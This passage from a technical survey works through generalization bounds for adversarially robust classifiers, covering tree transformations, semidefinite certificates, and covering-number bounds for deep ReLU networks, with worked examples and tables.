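The 2024 experiments tested only binary linear classifiers. They used the digit pairs 0/1 and 3/8 from MNIST, with about 12,000 training images per task, and the pairs plane/dog and cat/dog from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 per task. Bertolace and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and three adversarial methods. FGSM moves every pixel once by ε in the direction that increases the loss, PGD repeats smaller steps of this kind, and TRADES is the training method of Zhang and colleagues.

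They measured accuracy on test images altered by FGSM. For a linear classifier with two classes, one FGSM step moves each pixel by ε in the direction that reduces the margin, as in the closed form. The test therefore used the worst attack in the ball, unless the software clipped the pixels to their valid range.

On 0/1, the margin-based method and FGSM training were both very accurate, with FGSM training slightly better under stronger attacks. On 3/8, the margin-based method was clearly more accurate than the other adversarial methods. It was also the most accurate on plane/dog, and it was more accurate than ordinary training on cat/dog, where an ordinary linear classifier does no better than chance even on clean images.

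These differences are weak evidence about the attacks used in training, because FGSM already finds the worst input for a linear classifier and PGD cannot do better. The methods differed in the loss, the limit on the weights and the optimization. FGSM and PGD training ran stochastic gradient descent for 10 epochs with one random seed, while a convex solver handled the linear program.

A second measure, RoMA, estimates how often random perturbations cause a misclassification. The table gives mean scores in per cent, where higher is better.

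| Task | Ordinary, ε = 0.05 | Margin-based, ε = 0.05 | Ordinary, ε = 0.20 | Margin-based, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0/1 | 99.95 | 99.91 | 99.94 | 99.52 |
| Digits 3/8 | 96.74 | 95.96 | 96.64 | 85.99 |
| Plane/dog | 68.73 | 83.01 | 68.69 | 71.58 |
| Cat/dog | 51.70 | 61.21 | 51.74 | 56.21 |

At ε = 0.05, the margin-based method raises the plane/dog score from 68.73 to 83.01. At ε = 0.20, it lowers the 3/8 score from 96.64 to 85.99. Bertolace and colleagues say that the two methods are comparably robust where attacks are difficult, as on 0/1, and that the margin-based method is much more robust on CIFAR-10. They do not discuss the drop of more than 10 points on 3/8.

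The scores for ordinary training hardly change when ε quadruples, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel. If 784 weights of equal size have an ℓ1 norm of 1, independent uniform changes of up to ε to the pixels move the score by a root-mean-square amount of about ε/48, while the worst attack moves it by ε.

The reported standard deviations also support this. For ordinary training on plane/dog at ε = 0.05, the standard deviation is 46.20. If every image scored either 0 or 100, a mean of 68.73 would imply a standard deviation of 46.4. Nearly every image was therefore either always classified correctly or always misclassified under random noise, and the mean is probably close to the accuracy on clean images. If this reading is right, the gain on plane/dog is mainly a gain in ordinary accuracy, while the fall on 3/8 results from demanding larger margins. This reading is compatible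 with the method's better result on 3/8 under FGSM, which measures the worst case.

Bertolace and colleagues report no numerical values of their bound for these classifiers. With the missing logarithm restored, its complexity term for 3/8 is 1.40 at ε = 0.05, which makes the bound vacuous, and 0.35 at ε = 0.20. At ε = 0.20, the bound can be useful only if most training images have margins well above 0.20 under an ℓ1 limit of 1, because the loss reaches zero only at a margin of 0.40.

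## Neural networks with a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss

A neural network with one hidden layer and two classes has the score

h(x) = Σ_u v_u · ReLU(a_u·x),

where ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), the vector a_u holds the input weights of hidden unit u, and v_u is that unit's output weight. With k classes, each class j has its own vector v_j of output weights. The shifted hinge loss handles such a network through a single Lipschitz constant. Other surrogates use the individual weights, which can give a tighter bound.

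In such a network, unlike in a linear classifier, the most damaging change to one pixel depends on the other pixels, because they affect which hidden units are on. Unit u is on when a_u·x' is positive. The score is linear within any region where the same units stay on, but one ball can contain a huge number of these regions, and the score is neither convex nor concave across them. A gradient-based attack may therefore stop at an input that is not the worst. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, reported that exact methods could take several hours or longer on a single example, even for networks with only a few hundred hidden units.

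We can avoid this problem by using a computable margin M̂(x, y) that is never above the worst-case margin M_ε(x, y), so that its ramp loss is never below the worst-case loss. A positive M̂ certifies that no attack within the ball can succeed on that input. Because M̂ is an explicit function of the clean example, we can bound the complexity of the class of all such functions without handling a minimum over the ball. Replacing M with M̂ in the margin bound for the natural risk then gives a bound on the robust risk. The first term of this bound is the share of training examples with M̂ ≤ γ, so a loose M̂ can increase it by counting safe examples as failures.

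### The supremum and tree transformations

*Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) builds M̂ by changing the scores. Its supremum transformation replaces h(x) with its worst value in the ball, which is the lowest if y = +1 and the highest if y = −1. For two classes, this gives the exact worst-case loss.

For k classes, the transformation treats each score separately. It gives the true class its lowest score in the ball and each rival its highest, although no single x' may produce all these scores at once. Take the earlier linear classifier with w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (0.7, 0.7) and a clean margin of 0.6. With ε = 0.1, the transformation lowers the true class's score by 0.2 and raises its rival's by 0.14, leaving a margin of 0.26. But an attack that lowers both pixels by 0.1 also lowers the rival's score by 0.14, so the true worst-case margin is 0.54.

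In return, the ℓ1 norms of different classes no longer mix. For linear classifiers with ‖w_j‖₂ ≤ Λ and ‖w_j‖₁ ≤ B for every class, Khim and Loh obtain the complexity terms

(8k/γ)·Λr/√n + (4k/γ)·εB/√n

under an ℓ∞ attack. Both grow linearly in k, while the exact worst-case margin led Yin and colleagues to a factor of k^(3/2). The transformation thus removes a factor of √k from the perturbation term at the price of a larger first term.

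The supremum transformation still requires the lowest and highest scores of a network, which are as hard to find as before. The tree transformation replaces them with bounds. Consider two hidden units and the label y = +1, so that the adversary wants to minimize

v₁·ReLU(a₁·x') + v₂·ReLU(a₂·x').

The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima, so we can let the adversary choose a separate x' for each unit. Because ReLU never decreases, a unit with a positive output weight contributes least where a_u·x' is lowest, and one with a negative output weight where a_u·x' is highest. Each a_u·x' is linear and ranges over a_u·x ± ε‖a_u‖₁. The transformed score is therefore

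Σ_u v_u · ReLU( a_u·x − sign(v_u)·ε‖a_u‖₁ ).

For y = −1 the sign of the shift is reversed.

Let a₁ = (1, 1), a₂ = (1, −1), v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, and take x = (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.2. The clean score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The tree transformation lowers the first unit's input by 0.4 and raises the second's by 0.4, which gives a score of 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The true minimum over the ball is 0.6, because both units stay active there and the score equals 2x₂. The two values differ because the tree transformation moves the first pixel down for one unit and up for the other, which no single perturbation can do.

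In deeper networks, repeating the argument gives a separate perturbation to every path from the first hidden layer to the output, and these paths form the tree. Two hidden layers of 100 units each have 10,000 paths, and three have a million. The shift on a path depends only on its first unit and on the sign of the product of the later weights, so computing a lower and an upper value for each unit, layer by layer, is enough, as in interval arithmetic. This removes the need to restrict the signs of the weights, which Khim and Loh suggest because they consider the computation over all paths prohibitive for large networks.

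Their risk bounds need limits on the weights. Let the network have D hidden layers and inputs of Euclidean length at most r. In each layer after the first, the absolute weights into any one unit sum to at most a fixed limit, and α is the product of these limits. In the first layer, β₂ bounds the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of all squared weights) and β₁ bounds every ‖a_u‖₁. The transformed scores then have complexity at most

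α(β₂r + β₁ε) · (1 + √(2D log 2)) / √n.

The proof removes one layer at a time until only a linear score and its shift remain. This last step uses only the Euclidean length of a single a_u, so β₂ can be the length of the longest such vector instead of the Frobenius norm. With two classes and the ramp loss, the robust risk bound contains this complexity multiplied by 2/γ. With k classes, the factor is 8k/γ, and the limit on the output layer applies to each class separately.

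The capped-margin argument from the natural bound also applies to the transformed scores and halves the constant to 4k/γ. For ten classes, one hidden layer, n = 60,000 and α(β₂r + β₁ε) = γ = 1, the term containing this constant falls from 0.71 to 0.36.

The tree transformation can be loose by an arbitrarily large factor. Adding two identical units with output weights L and −L to a network leaves the score unchanged at every input because the units cancel, but wherever both stay on, the transformation moves their combined output by 2Lε‖a_u‖₁. The result therefore depends on the function and on the weights that represent it. Khim and Loh show that the transformation never moves the score by more than εαβ₁. It is exact when the same pixel changes are worst for every unit.

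### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the gradient. Within the ball, a score can change by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient there. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient at x' is

Σ_u s_u v_u a_u,

where s_u is 1 if unit u is on at x' and 0 if it is off.

They first let every s_u take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not the pattern occurs in the ball. The ℓ1 norm of a vector g is the maximum of t·g over all t with entries between −1 and 1, so the problem becomes to maximize

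Σ_u s_u v_u (t·a_u)

over s and t. This resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about splitting a graph in two. The standard remedy for MAXCUT is a semidefinite relaxation, and it works here as well. Substitute s_u = (1 + s'_u)/2, so that all variables lie between −1 and 1, and collect the constant 1, t and s' in one long vector. The objective involves only products of two entries. Replace these products with the entries of a matrix P that is positive semidefinite and has no diagonal entry above 1. The result is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Write G(v) for its maximum. Then, for every x' in the ball,

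y·h(x') ≥ y·h(x) − ε·G(v).

For the two-unit network above, the largest ℓ1 norm over all patterns is 2, and G(v) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The table compares the resulting lower bounds on the margin at two inputs, with y = +1 and ε = 0.2. The last column uses a simpler bound that Raghunathan and colleagues also describe. It is the product of ε√d, the spectral norm of the first layer (the largest factor by which that layer can lengthen a vector), and the Euclidean length of v.

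| Input | Clean margin | True lowest margin | Tree | Semidefinite | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

At (0, 1) the second unit is off throughout the ball, so the units cannot conflict and the tree transformation is exact. The semidefinite penalty depends only on the weights, so it is the same at both inputs and one solution serves every example. However, it also counts units that are off everywhere near x. By Grothendieck's inequality, replacing the products with matrix entries increases the maximum by a factor of less than 1.79. Any looseness beyond that factor must come from the earlier steps, which bound the change by the largest gradient and allow activation patterns that never occur in the ball.

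Raghunathan and colleagues print a matrix that pairs the constant 1 with s' instead of t, and Yin and colleagues copy it. For a single unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the printed matrix gives G = 1. An adversary who lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε reduces this score by 2ε when the unit stays on, so the printed certificate is false. Pairing the constant with t gives the correct value, G = 2, and the table uses this corrected matrix.

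The certificate can also be used in training. Convex duality turns the maximization over P into a minimization in which every choice of the dual variables gives a valid upper bound on G. Gradient steps can then adjust these variables together with the weights, and the operation that takes the most computation is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 4.2% test error on clean images and a certificate that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the test error above 35%. This 35% bound is valid only if their software used the correct pairing. If it did, the bound extends to new images without a complexity term, because the network was fixed before the test. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

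Later work tightened the relaxation. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) described previous relaxations as loose on networks not trained against them and proposed a tighter one for ReLU networks of any depth. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied this tighter relaxation for a least-squares version of the attack problem. He proved that it is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and explained why it is usually conservative for several. The generalization bound of Yin and colleagues uses the original relaxation.

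### One penalty for all classes

With k classes, an attack can reduce the true class's lead over rival j by at most ε·G(v_y − v_j). Yin and colleagues replace these separate penalties with a single one:

M̂(x, y) = M(x, y) − 2ε · max over j of G(v_j).

This is valid because G(v_y − v_j) is at most G(v_y) + G(v_j). It also requires only one semidefinite program per class instead of one per pair of classes, which means 10 instead of 45 for ten classes and 1,000 instead of 499,500 for a thousand.

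The single penalty can be far too large. For example, the appendix of Khim and Loh describes a network with three inputs, hidden units with weights (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), and class vectors (1, 1), (−a, −a) and (−b, −b). The values of G for the three classes are 66, 66a and 66b. Let a = 0.5, b = 10 and ε = 0.1, and let the input be (1, 1, 1) with true class 1. The scores are 66, −33 and −660, so the margin is 99.

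The worst attack lowers every input by 0.1, which shrinks all scores by 10% and leaves a margin of 89.1. The tree transformation and the separate semidefinite penalties both give exactly this value. The single penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 660 = 132, which leaves a margin of −33. A safe input therefore counts as a failure because class 3 has large weights, even though that class never comes close to winning.

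The single penalty also does not account for cancellation between classes. Adding the same vector to every v_j leaves all margins unchanged at every input but can make the penalty arbitrarily large.

Khim and Loh use the same network with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 as an example where the single penalty is better than the tree transformation. They compute the penalty as 79.2ε because they take b as the largest multiplier and overlook the first class's multiplier of 1. The correct penalty is 132ε, which is larger than the tree transformation's 99ε. Their conclusion that neither surrogate is always better still holds. If the two-unit network has class scores h/2 and −h/2, the single penalty gives the semidefinite values in the table, which are better than the tree values at one input and worse at the other.

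### Theorem 8 and its proof

Theorem 8 of Yin and colleagues limits four quantities:

- s₁ and s₂ bound the spectral norms of the first and second layers;
- b₁ bounds the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights;
- b₂ bounds the sum of the Euclidean norms of the k class vectors.

Let d_max be the largest of the input dimension, the number of hidden units and k. With inputs of Euclidean length at most r, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most

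(share of the sample with M̂ ≤ γ) + (1/γ)·[ 4/n^(3/2) + 60 log(n) log(2d_max)·C·r/√n + 2εb₁b₂/√n ] + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where C = ( (b₁s₂)^(2/3) + (b₂s₁)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The proof removes the ramp loss by contraction, then splits the remaining Rademacher complexity into a clean-margin term and a penalty term. For the clean-margin term, Yin and colleagues use a covering bound for networks with bounded spectral norms. This bound treats the scores as one vector, which avoids the factor of k that would come from summing over the k classes.

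The penalty is the same number for every example in the sample. It can therefore correlate with the random signs only through their sum, and its complexity is at most the largest possible penalty divided by 2√n. To find the largest penalty, note that no entry of P can exceed 1 in absolute value, which gives

G(v) ≤ Σ_u |v_u|·‖a_u‖₁ ≤ (largest |v_u|)·b₁.

Yin and colleagues then replace the largest output weight with b₂, so the penalty is at most 2εb₁b₂. The correction to the printed matrix does not affect this step. The middle expression times ε is also the most that the tree transformation can change the score. Any advantage of the semidefinite relaxation over the tree transformation therefore appears only in the first term of the bound, not in the complexity term.

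As in the paper's Theorem 4, the printed result omits the factor of 2 from the uniform bound. The penalty term is still correct because the paper's proof bounds its complexity by twice the value derived above. The two clean terms must be doubled, so one becomes 8/n^(3/2) and the constant in the other becomes 120.

If b₁ stays fixed, the input dimension d appears only inside a logarithm, which is why ℓ1 limits on the first layer are recommended. But the constants are large. With n = 60,000 and d = 784, the clean term as printed is about 20·C·r/γ, so the bound is vacuous unless C·r/γ is below 0.05.

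### The number of classes inside a norm

The bound in Theorem 8 can grow linearly in the number of classes k, as the 8k/γ of Khim and Loh does, even though k appears explicitly only through log(2d_max). The linear growth comes from b₂, which is a sum over classes. If every class vector has Euclidean norm Λ, then b₂ = kΛ, and the penalty term grows linearly in k. So does the clean term once k is large, because C is at least b₂s₁ = kΛs₁.

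The table shows this growth for 100 hidden units with Λ = 1, s₁ = 1 and b₁ = 100, for example when each unit takes a different pixel as input with weight 1. It uses the smallest s₂ possible for k class vectors of this length.

| Classes | b₂ | Clean factor C | Penalty factor b₁b₂ | b₁ times the largest output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 134 | 1,000 | at most 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 283 | 10,000 | at most 100 |
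| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,770 | 100,000 | at most 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 13,400 | 1,000,000 | at most 100 |

When there are few classes, most of C comes from b₁, and C grows slowly with the number of classes. From 1,000 to 10,000 classes, C grows 7.6-fold, close to the tenfold increase that linear growth would give.

The penalty term need not grow with k. The proof requires only the largest output weight, which is at most Λ however many classes there are. Limiting that weight directly and using it in place of b₂ removes k from the penalty term, as the last column shows. The clean term still contains b₂, and it depends logarithmically on k only if the sum of the class vectors' norms stays bounded as classes are added. This condition is even more restrictive than the joint limit on Σ‖w_j‖₂² for linear classifiers.

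### A test of ℓ1 penalties on a deeper network

In 2018, Yin and colleagues tested the recommended ℓ1 limits on a ReLU network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it on all MNIST training images with the same ℓ1 penalty they had used for their linear classifiers, generating the altered images with PGD. The gap between training and test error under PGD attack shrank as the penalty increased.

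Theorem 8 covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it does not apply to this network. The experiment also did not compute the semidefinite surrogate. Since PGD can underestimate both error rates, their difference can be smaller or larger than the true robust generalization gap. The result supports using ℓ1 penalties against this particular attack.

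## Deep networks with the exact worst-case loss

The surrogates in the previous section bound a network's robust risk. They do not bound its robust generalization gap, which is the robust risk minus the worst-case error on the training sample, because a loose M̂ overstates that error. Xiao and colleagues raise this objection to the tree transformation, the semidefinite relaxation, and a surrogate by Gao and Wang (2021) that evaluates the loss at the FGSM input. FGSM can miss the worst input, so Gao and Wang's surrogate may even lie below the worst-case loss.

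Bounding the gap requires bounding the complexity of the exact worst-case losses φ(M_ε(x, y)). Xiao and colleagues proved such a bound for networks of any depth in a 2022 preprint, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in June 2026.

The network here has L weight matrices and computes

f(x) = W_L ReLU( W_{L−1} ReLU( … ReLU(W₁x) … ) ).

The matrix W_j has d_j rows and d_{j−1} columns, where d₀ = d is the input dimension. The last matrix has one row if there are two classes and k rows, one per class, if there are more. Every clean input has Euclidean length at most r.

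### Why peeling off layers fails

Without an adversary, one can remove the layers one at a time. If the last layer is a single vector of length at most Λ_L, its largest correlation with the random signs is Λ_L times the length of the signed sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. A contraction step then removes the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2, leaving the complexity of networks with one fewer layer. Repeating this down to the first layer gives a bound of order 2^L·r·Λ₁⋯Λ_L/√n, where Λ_j limits the Frobenius norm of W_j. Xiao and colleagues credit this technique to Neyshabur and colleagues (2015), and the reduction of 2^L to √L to Golowich and colleagues (2018).

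Every step of this argument evaluates the smaller network on the same n inputs. This fails with an adversary, even for a network with one pixel and one hidden unit. Let the score be v·ReLU(x) and the label +1. If v = 1, the adversary lowers x to x − ε, and if v = −1, it raises x to x + ε. The input to the first layer therefore depends on the sign of a weight in the second. Peeling off v leaves the first layer evaluated at inputs chosen against the whole network, which are generally not the worst inputs for the first layer alone. The remaining expression is not the adversarial complexity of the smaller network, so the induction cannot continue.

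### The clean bound to match

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used covering numbers instead. Their bound is the usual standard of comparison for the robust case. It limits the spectral norm of W_j to s_j and the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its rows to b_j. As Yin and colleagues quote it for a single score, the clean complexity is at most

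4/n^(3/2) + 26 log(n) log(2d_max)·(r/√n)·s₁⋯s_L·( Σ_j (b_j/s_j)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where d_max is the largest of d₀, …, d_L. For L = 2, the norms combine into the factor C of the previous section.

The layer widths appear explicitly only inside a logarithm because of Maurey's sparsification lemma. A matrix W whose entries have absolute values summing to a is a weighted average of matrices with a single nonzero entry of a or −a. If we draw N of these matrices at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, their average differs from W by at most a/√N in root-mean-square Frobenius norm, so at least one such average is that close to W. There are at most (2d_j d_{j−1})^N such averages, so the logarithm of their number is at most N log(2d_j d_{j−1}).

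Sparsification gives a smaller logarithm than a grid when the accuracy is coarse, but a larger one when it is fine. For a 100 by 100 matrix with a = 10, sparsification at an accuracy of 1 requires N = 100 and gives a logarithm of about 990, compared with about 34,000 for a grid over all 10,000 entries. At an accuracy of 0.1, the logarithm is about 99,000 for sparsification and 57,000 for the grid.

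Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky cover the products of W_j with the outputs of the layer below, which they treat as fixed once they have covered the earlier layers. With an adversary, those outputs also depend on the later layers, so this proof fails at the same point as peeling.

### Comparing two networks at one input

A covering argument requires showing that two networks with similar weights have similar worst-case losses. This is difficult because the adversary may choose a different input against each network. Xiao and colleagues solve this problem with a short lemma.

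Fix an example and let g₁(x') and g₂(x') be the losses of the two networks at an altered input x'. Let x₁ and x₂ be the worst inputs for each, and suppose that g₁(x₁) is the larger of the two worst-case losses. Since x₂ is the worst input for the second network, g₂(x₂) ≥ g₂(x₁), and therefore

g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂) ≤ g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₁).

The worst-case losses thus differ by no more than the ordinary losses do at the single input x₁. Xiao and colleagues call this input an intermediate adversarial example. The proof uses only the fact that x₁ lies in the ball, so it doesn't require a formula for x₁.

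The choice between the two inputs matters. Suppose x = 1, ε = 0.2, the label is +1, and two linear scores have weights 1 and −0.5. Their lowest margins are 0.8, at x' = 0.8, and −0.6, at x' = 1.2, which differ by 1.4. The second score has the lower margin and hence the larger loss, so the lemma uses x' = 1.2, where the margins differ by 1.8. At x' = 0.8 they differ by only 1.2, which is too small to bound the difference of 1.4.

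Both networks now receive the same input, so we can exchange their layers one at a time. Under an ℓp attack, the Euclidean length of any altered input is at most

R = r + ε·max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)).

The ℓ2 norm of an attacked input is at most R, where R = r + ε for an ℓ2 attack and R = r + ε√d for an ℓ∞ attack. If two versions of W_j differ by at most δ_j in norm, replacing one with the other changes the output by at most δ_j·R times the product of the norm limits of the other layers. ReLU doesn't increase this bound because it never increases the distance between two vectors. Summing the bounds over the layers gives a bound on the total change in the output.

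### From a grid of weights to a bound

It remains to cover the weights themselves. The matrices with d_j rows, d_{j−1} columns and Frobenius norm at most Λ_j have a cover of at most (3Λ_j/δ_j)^(d_j d_{j−1}) matrices at accuracy δ_j. Choose the δ_j so that every layer contributes an equal share of the permitted error η. Let P be the total number of weights in the network. For two classes and the ramp loss, the logarithm of the covering number is then at most

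P·log( 3L·R·Λ₁⋯Λ_L/(γη) ).

Dudley's chaining argument turns this into the binary theorem of Xiao and colleagues:

Rad(worst-case losses) ≤ (24/(γ√n))·R·Λ₁⋯Λ_L·√( P log(3L) ).

The printed theorem replaces R with a slightly larger quantity because it measures the clean inputs in the attack's norm before converting to Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ attack, this quantity is √d times the sum of ε and the largest pixel value.

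The theorem holds as printed, but its proof needs a small repair. The last steps give a constant of 48 instead of 24 and assume that some network in the class has zero worst-case loss everywhere. Starting the chaining at the network whose weights are all zero removes this assumption and brings the constant below 24.

The proof also does not need Frobenius norms. It uses only the fact that a matrix multiplies a vector's length by at most its norm, which also holds for the spectral norm, and the count of covering matrices is the same for any norm. We can therefore replace every Λ_j with the spectral limit s_j, which can be much smaller. For example, a 100 by 100 matrix with orthogonal rows of length 1 has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, so with three such layers the product of the norms falls from 1,000 to 1.

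The robust margin bound also contains the share of training examples with M_ε ≤ γ, which is hard to compute for a deep network. As with the surrogates, a certified lower bound can replace M_ε. The certificate adds no complexity term to the bound, so one can choose it after training and use a different one for each example.

Because of the factor √P, the theorem needs many examples to give a useful bound. As with linear classifiers, γ is useful only below the largest possible margin, which is at most R·Λ₁⋯Λ_L for two classes. The complexity term in the risk bound is then at least 48√(P log(3L)/n), which is below 1 only if n exceeds about 4,000 times the number of weights. A better constant would lower this figure, but the required n would still grow with the number of weights. If every matrix has low rank q, fewer numbers determine it, and the 2024 paper discussed below notes that the dependence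 on width then falls from d_max to √(q·d_max).

Xiao and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that limits the ℓ1 norm of each row, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights into a unit. For an ℓ∞ attack, this version replaces R with the largest pixel value plus ε, which removes the √d in R. The bound still depends on the input dimension through P, which includes the d·d₁ weights of the first layer.

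### Many classes without k separate covers

For k classes, the bound on the complexity of the worst-case ramp losses is

(48/(γ√n))·R·Λ₁⋯Λ_L·√( P log(3L) ).

The constant is twice the binary one because the paper bounds the change in the margin by twice the Euclidean change in the score vector. (The factor √2 from Maurer's inequality would also do.)

Each network in the cover approximates the whole score vector, and therefore also the highest rival score. This lets the proof cover the multi-class loss class directly, without the lemma on maxima. Applying the binary theorem to each class's score and combining the k results would introduce an extra factor of order k, even though all the scores share the same hidden layers.

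Xiao and colleagues warn that their bound still depends on k. The last matrix has k rows, so it adds k·d_{L−1} weights to P, and the limit on its norm may also grow with k. The table shows both effects for a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units. The last two columns multiply √P by the norm of the last matrix when each class vector has length 1. The spectral column uses the smallest norm possible for k such vectors.

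| Classes | Weights P | √P | √P times Frobenius norm | √P times smallest spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79,400 | 282 | 891 | 282 |
| 100 | 88,400 | 297 | 2,970 | 297 |
| 1,000 | 178,400 | 422 | 13,400 | 1,340 |
| 10,000 | 1,078,400 | 1,040 | 104,000 | 10,400 |

If the norm of the last layer stays fixed, going from 10 to 1,000 classes increases the bound only 1.5-fold. If the class vectors have fixed length instead, the bound increases 15-fold with the Frobenius norm and at least 4.7-fold with the spectral norm. Once the last layer contains most of the weights, the values in both of these columns grow almost linearly in k.

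The bound depends explicitly on depth through P and log(3L), which together give a factor of order √(L log L) for layers of equal width. The product of the norms can matter far more. For example, ten layers with norm 2 contribute a factor of 1,024.

### Covering the perturbations instead

Awasthi and colleagues had already bounded the exact worst-case loss in 2020, but only for networks with one hidden layer. According to Xiao and colleagues, the general bound in that 2020 work contains a factor of order √(d·d₁·log n) in addition to the norms. The weight cover gives the same factor without the logarithm when L = 2. Awasthi and colleagues also proved a bound for ReLU networks that does not depend on the width, but it requires further assumptions on the weights and contains a quantity that depends on the training data.

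Mustafa and colleagues applied their grid of perturbations to deep networks as well as to linear classifiers, and it again adds an extra factor of √d. The grid must also be finer when the network is more sensitive to its input. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) estimate that the total extra factor is at least √(Ld), an estimate that assumes the layers have norms above 1.

In their restatement of Mustafa and colleagues' bound, k appears explicitly only inside a logarithm, as one of the layer widths. But the bound also contains b_L, the sum of the lengths of the k class vectors, so, as in Theorem 8 of Yin and colleagues, the dependence on k is logarithmic only if this sum stays fixed as classes are added. For linear classifiers, a fixed joint limit Σ‖w_j‖₂² ≤ Λ² was enough.

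### One cover for every input

*Bridging the Gap* removes the extra factors of √P and √d by making sparsification work when an adversary perturbs the inputs. Its central idea is a uniform cover, a single finite list of matrices that works for every set of inputs up to a given length. The averages from Maurey's lemma form such a list because their construction uses only the weights.

The printed proof has a gap at this point. A uniform cover, as the paper defines it, guarantees that for every set of inputs X, some matrix in the list has nearly the same product with X as W does. That matrix may depend on X. But in the proof, X consists of intermediate adversarial examples, which depend on both networks, including the matrix that is supposed to approximate W. The argument is therefore circular, because it chooses the matrix based on inputs that already depend on that matrix.

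We can repair this without enlarging the list. Apply Maurey's lemma to W itself, as above, to find an average W̃ with ‖W − W̃‖_F ≤ a/√N. Then for every vector x,

‖(W − W̃)x‖₂ ≤ (a/√N)·‖x‖₂.

This fixes W̃ before the adversary chooses an input, and the inequality holds for any input the adversary chooses. An average may slightly violate its layer's spectral limit, but replacing it with a nearby matrix that satisfies the limit at most doubles the error, which affects only the constants.

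Let a_j limit the sum of the absolute values of all entries of W_j. Dividing the permitted error among the layers so that the total list is as short as possible gives a logarithm of order

( R·s₁⋯s_L/(γη) )²·( Σ_j (a_j/s_j)^(2/3) )³·log(2d_max²).

The paper's own covering theorem leaves out some of these squares, but its final result has the right form. Chaining integrates the square root of this expression over η, and the complexity of the worst-case losses is then of order

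(R·s₁⋯s_L/(γ√n))·( Σ_j (a_j/s_j)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

up to logarithms of n and d_max. This is the clean bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky with R in place of r and a_j in place of b_j. The same formula covers any number of classes, and k enters explicitly only through d_max. But a_L sums over all class vectors, so it grows linearly in k if each vector keeps the same ℓ1 norm.

The drawback of this result is that it replaces b_j with a_j. Xiao and colleagues note that an early version of the clean bound also used a_j, and they consider the difference relatively minor. Yet a_j can exceed b_j by a factor of √d_{j−1} when the weights into each unit are all equally large. Returning to b_j is difficult. Approximating a weight vector of limited Euclidean length at every input in a ball requires a list of vectors whose size is exponential in d, because any difference between the weight vector and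 its approximation changes the output at some input in the ball.

The next table compares the bounds for three kinds of network. Each network has three layers, each with a 100 by 100 weight matrix of spectral norm 1. Each entry is the factor multiplying R/(γ√n), or r/(γ√n) for the clean bound, without constants and logarithms. For the perturbation grid, the table includes only the extra √d, since all norms are 1.

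| Every layer | Clean bound | Weight grid | Perturbation grid | Uniform cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 | 5.2 | 173 | 52 | 5.2 |
| Copies each unit to one unit of the next layer | 520 | 173 | 5,200 | 520 |
| Has weights ±0.1 and orthogonal rows | 520 | 173 | 5,200 | 5,200 |

The uniform cover gives a much better bound when most weights are zero. For dense layers, the weight grid's bound is 30 times smaller, although *Bridging the Gap* describes the weight grid as looser. That paper uses the weight grid with spectral norms. With the Frobenius norms of the journal version, its entries in the last two rows would be 1,000 times larger. The journal version compares its bound with the clean bound and with Awasthi and colleagues' bound but does not cite *Bridging the Gap*.

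In this table, the uniform cover is never worse than the perturbation grid. The paper claims that this holds in general, but its argument compares a_j with √d·b_j, and a_j can be larger in a hidden layer that receives more than d inputs.

The paper concludes that standard and robust generalization have nearly the same complexity. Two similar upper bounds do not establish this, because either may be far above the true complexity.

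### The √d that remains

Theorem 6 of Yin and colleagues seems to contradict a bound that depends only logarithmically on the dimension. For networks with s₁⋯s_L ≤ s under an ℓ∞ attack, it states that the complexity of the lowest margins is at least

c·s·( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) ),

where ‖X‖_F is the root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs and c is a positive constant. If all inputs have length r, then ‖X‖_F = r√n and the lower bound equals c·s·(r + ε√d)/√n. The bracket is exactly R for an ℓ∞ attack. The uniform-cover bound contains the same R, so it has the same √d, and its logarithmic dependence on dimension concerns only the other factors. The √d is the Euclidean length of the largest ℓ∞ perturbation divided by ε. Under an ℓ2 attack, R = r + ε and it disappears.

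Such a lower bound follows from the linear case. Since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), a network with two units per hidden layer can compute w·x exactly. The first layer computes w·x and −w·x, the middle layers pass both values on, and the last layer subtracts them. The spectral norms multiply to 2‖w‖₂, so the class contains every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ ≤ s/2. Its complexity is therefore at least that of these linear classifiers, and for linear classifiers with a Euclidean limit on w, the perturbation part is of order ε√(d/n).

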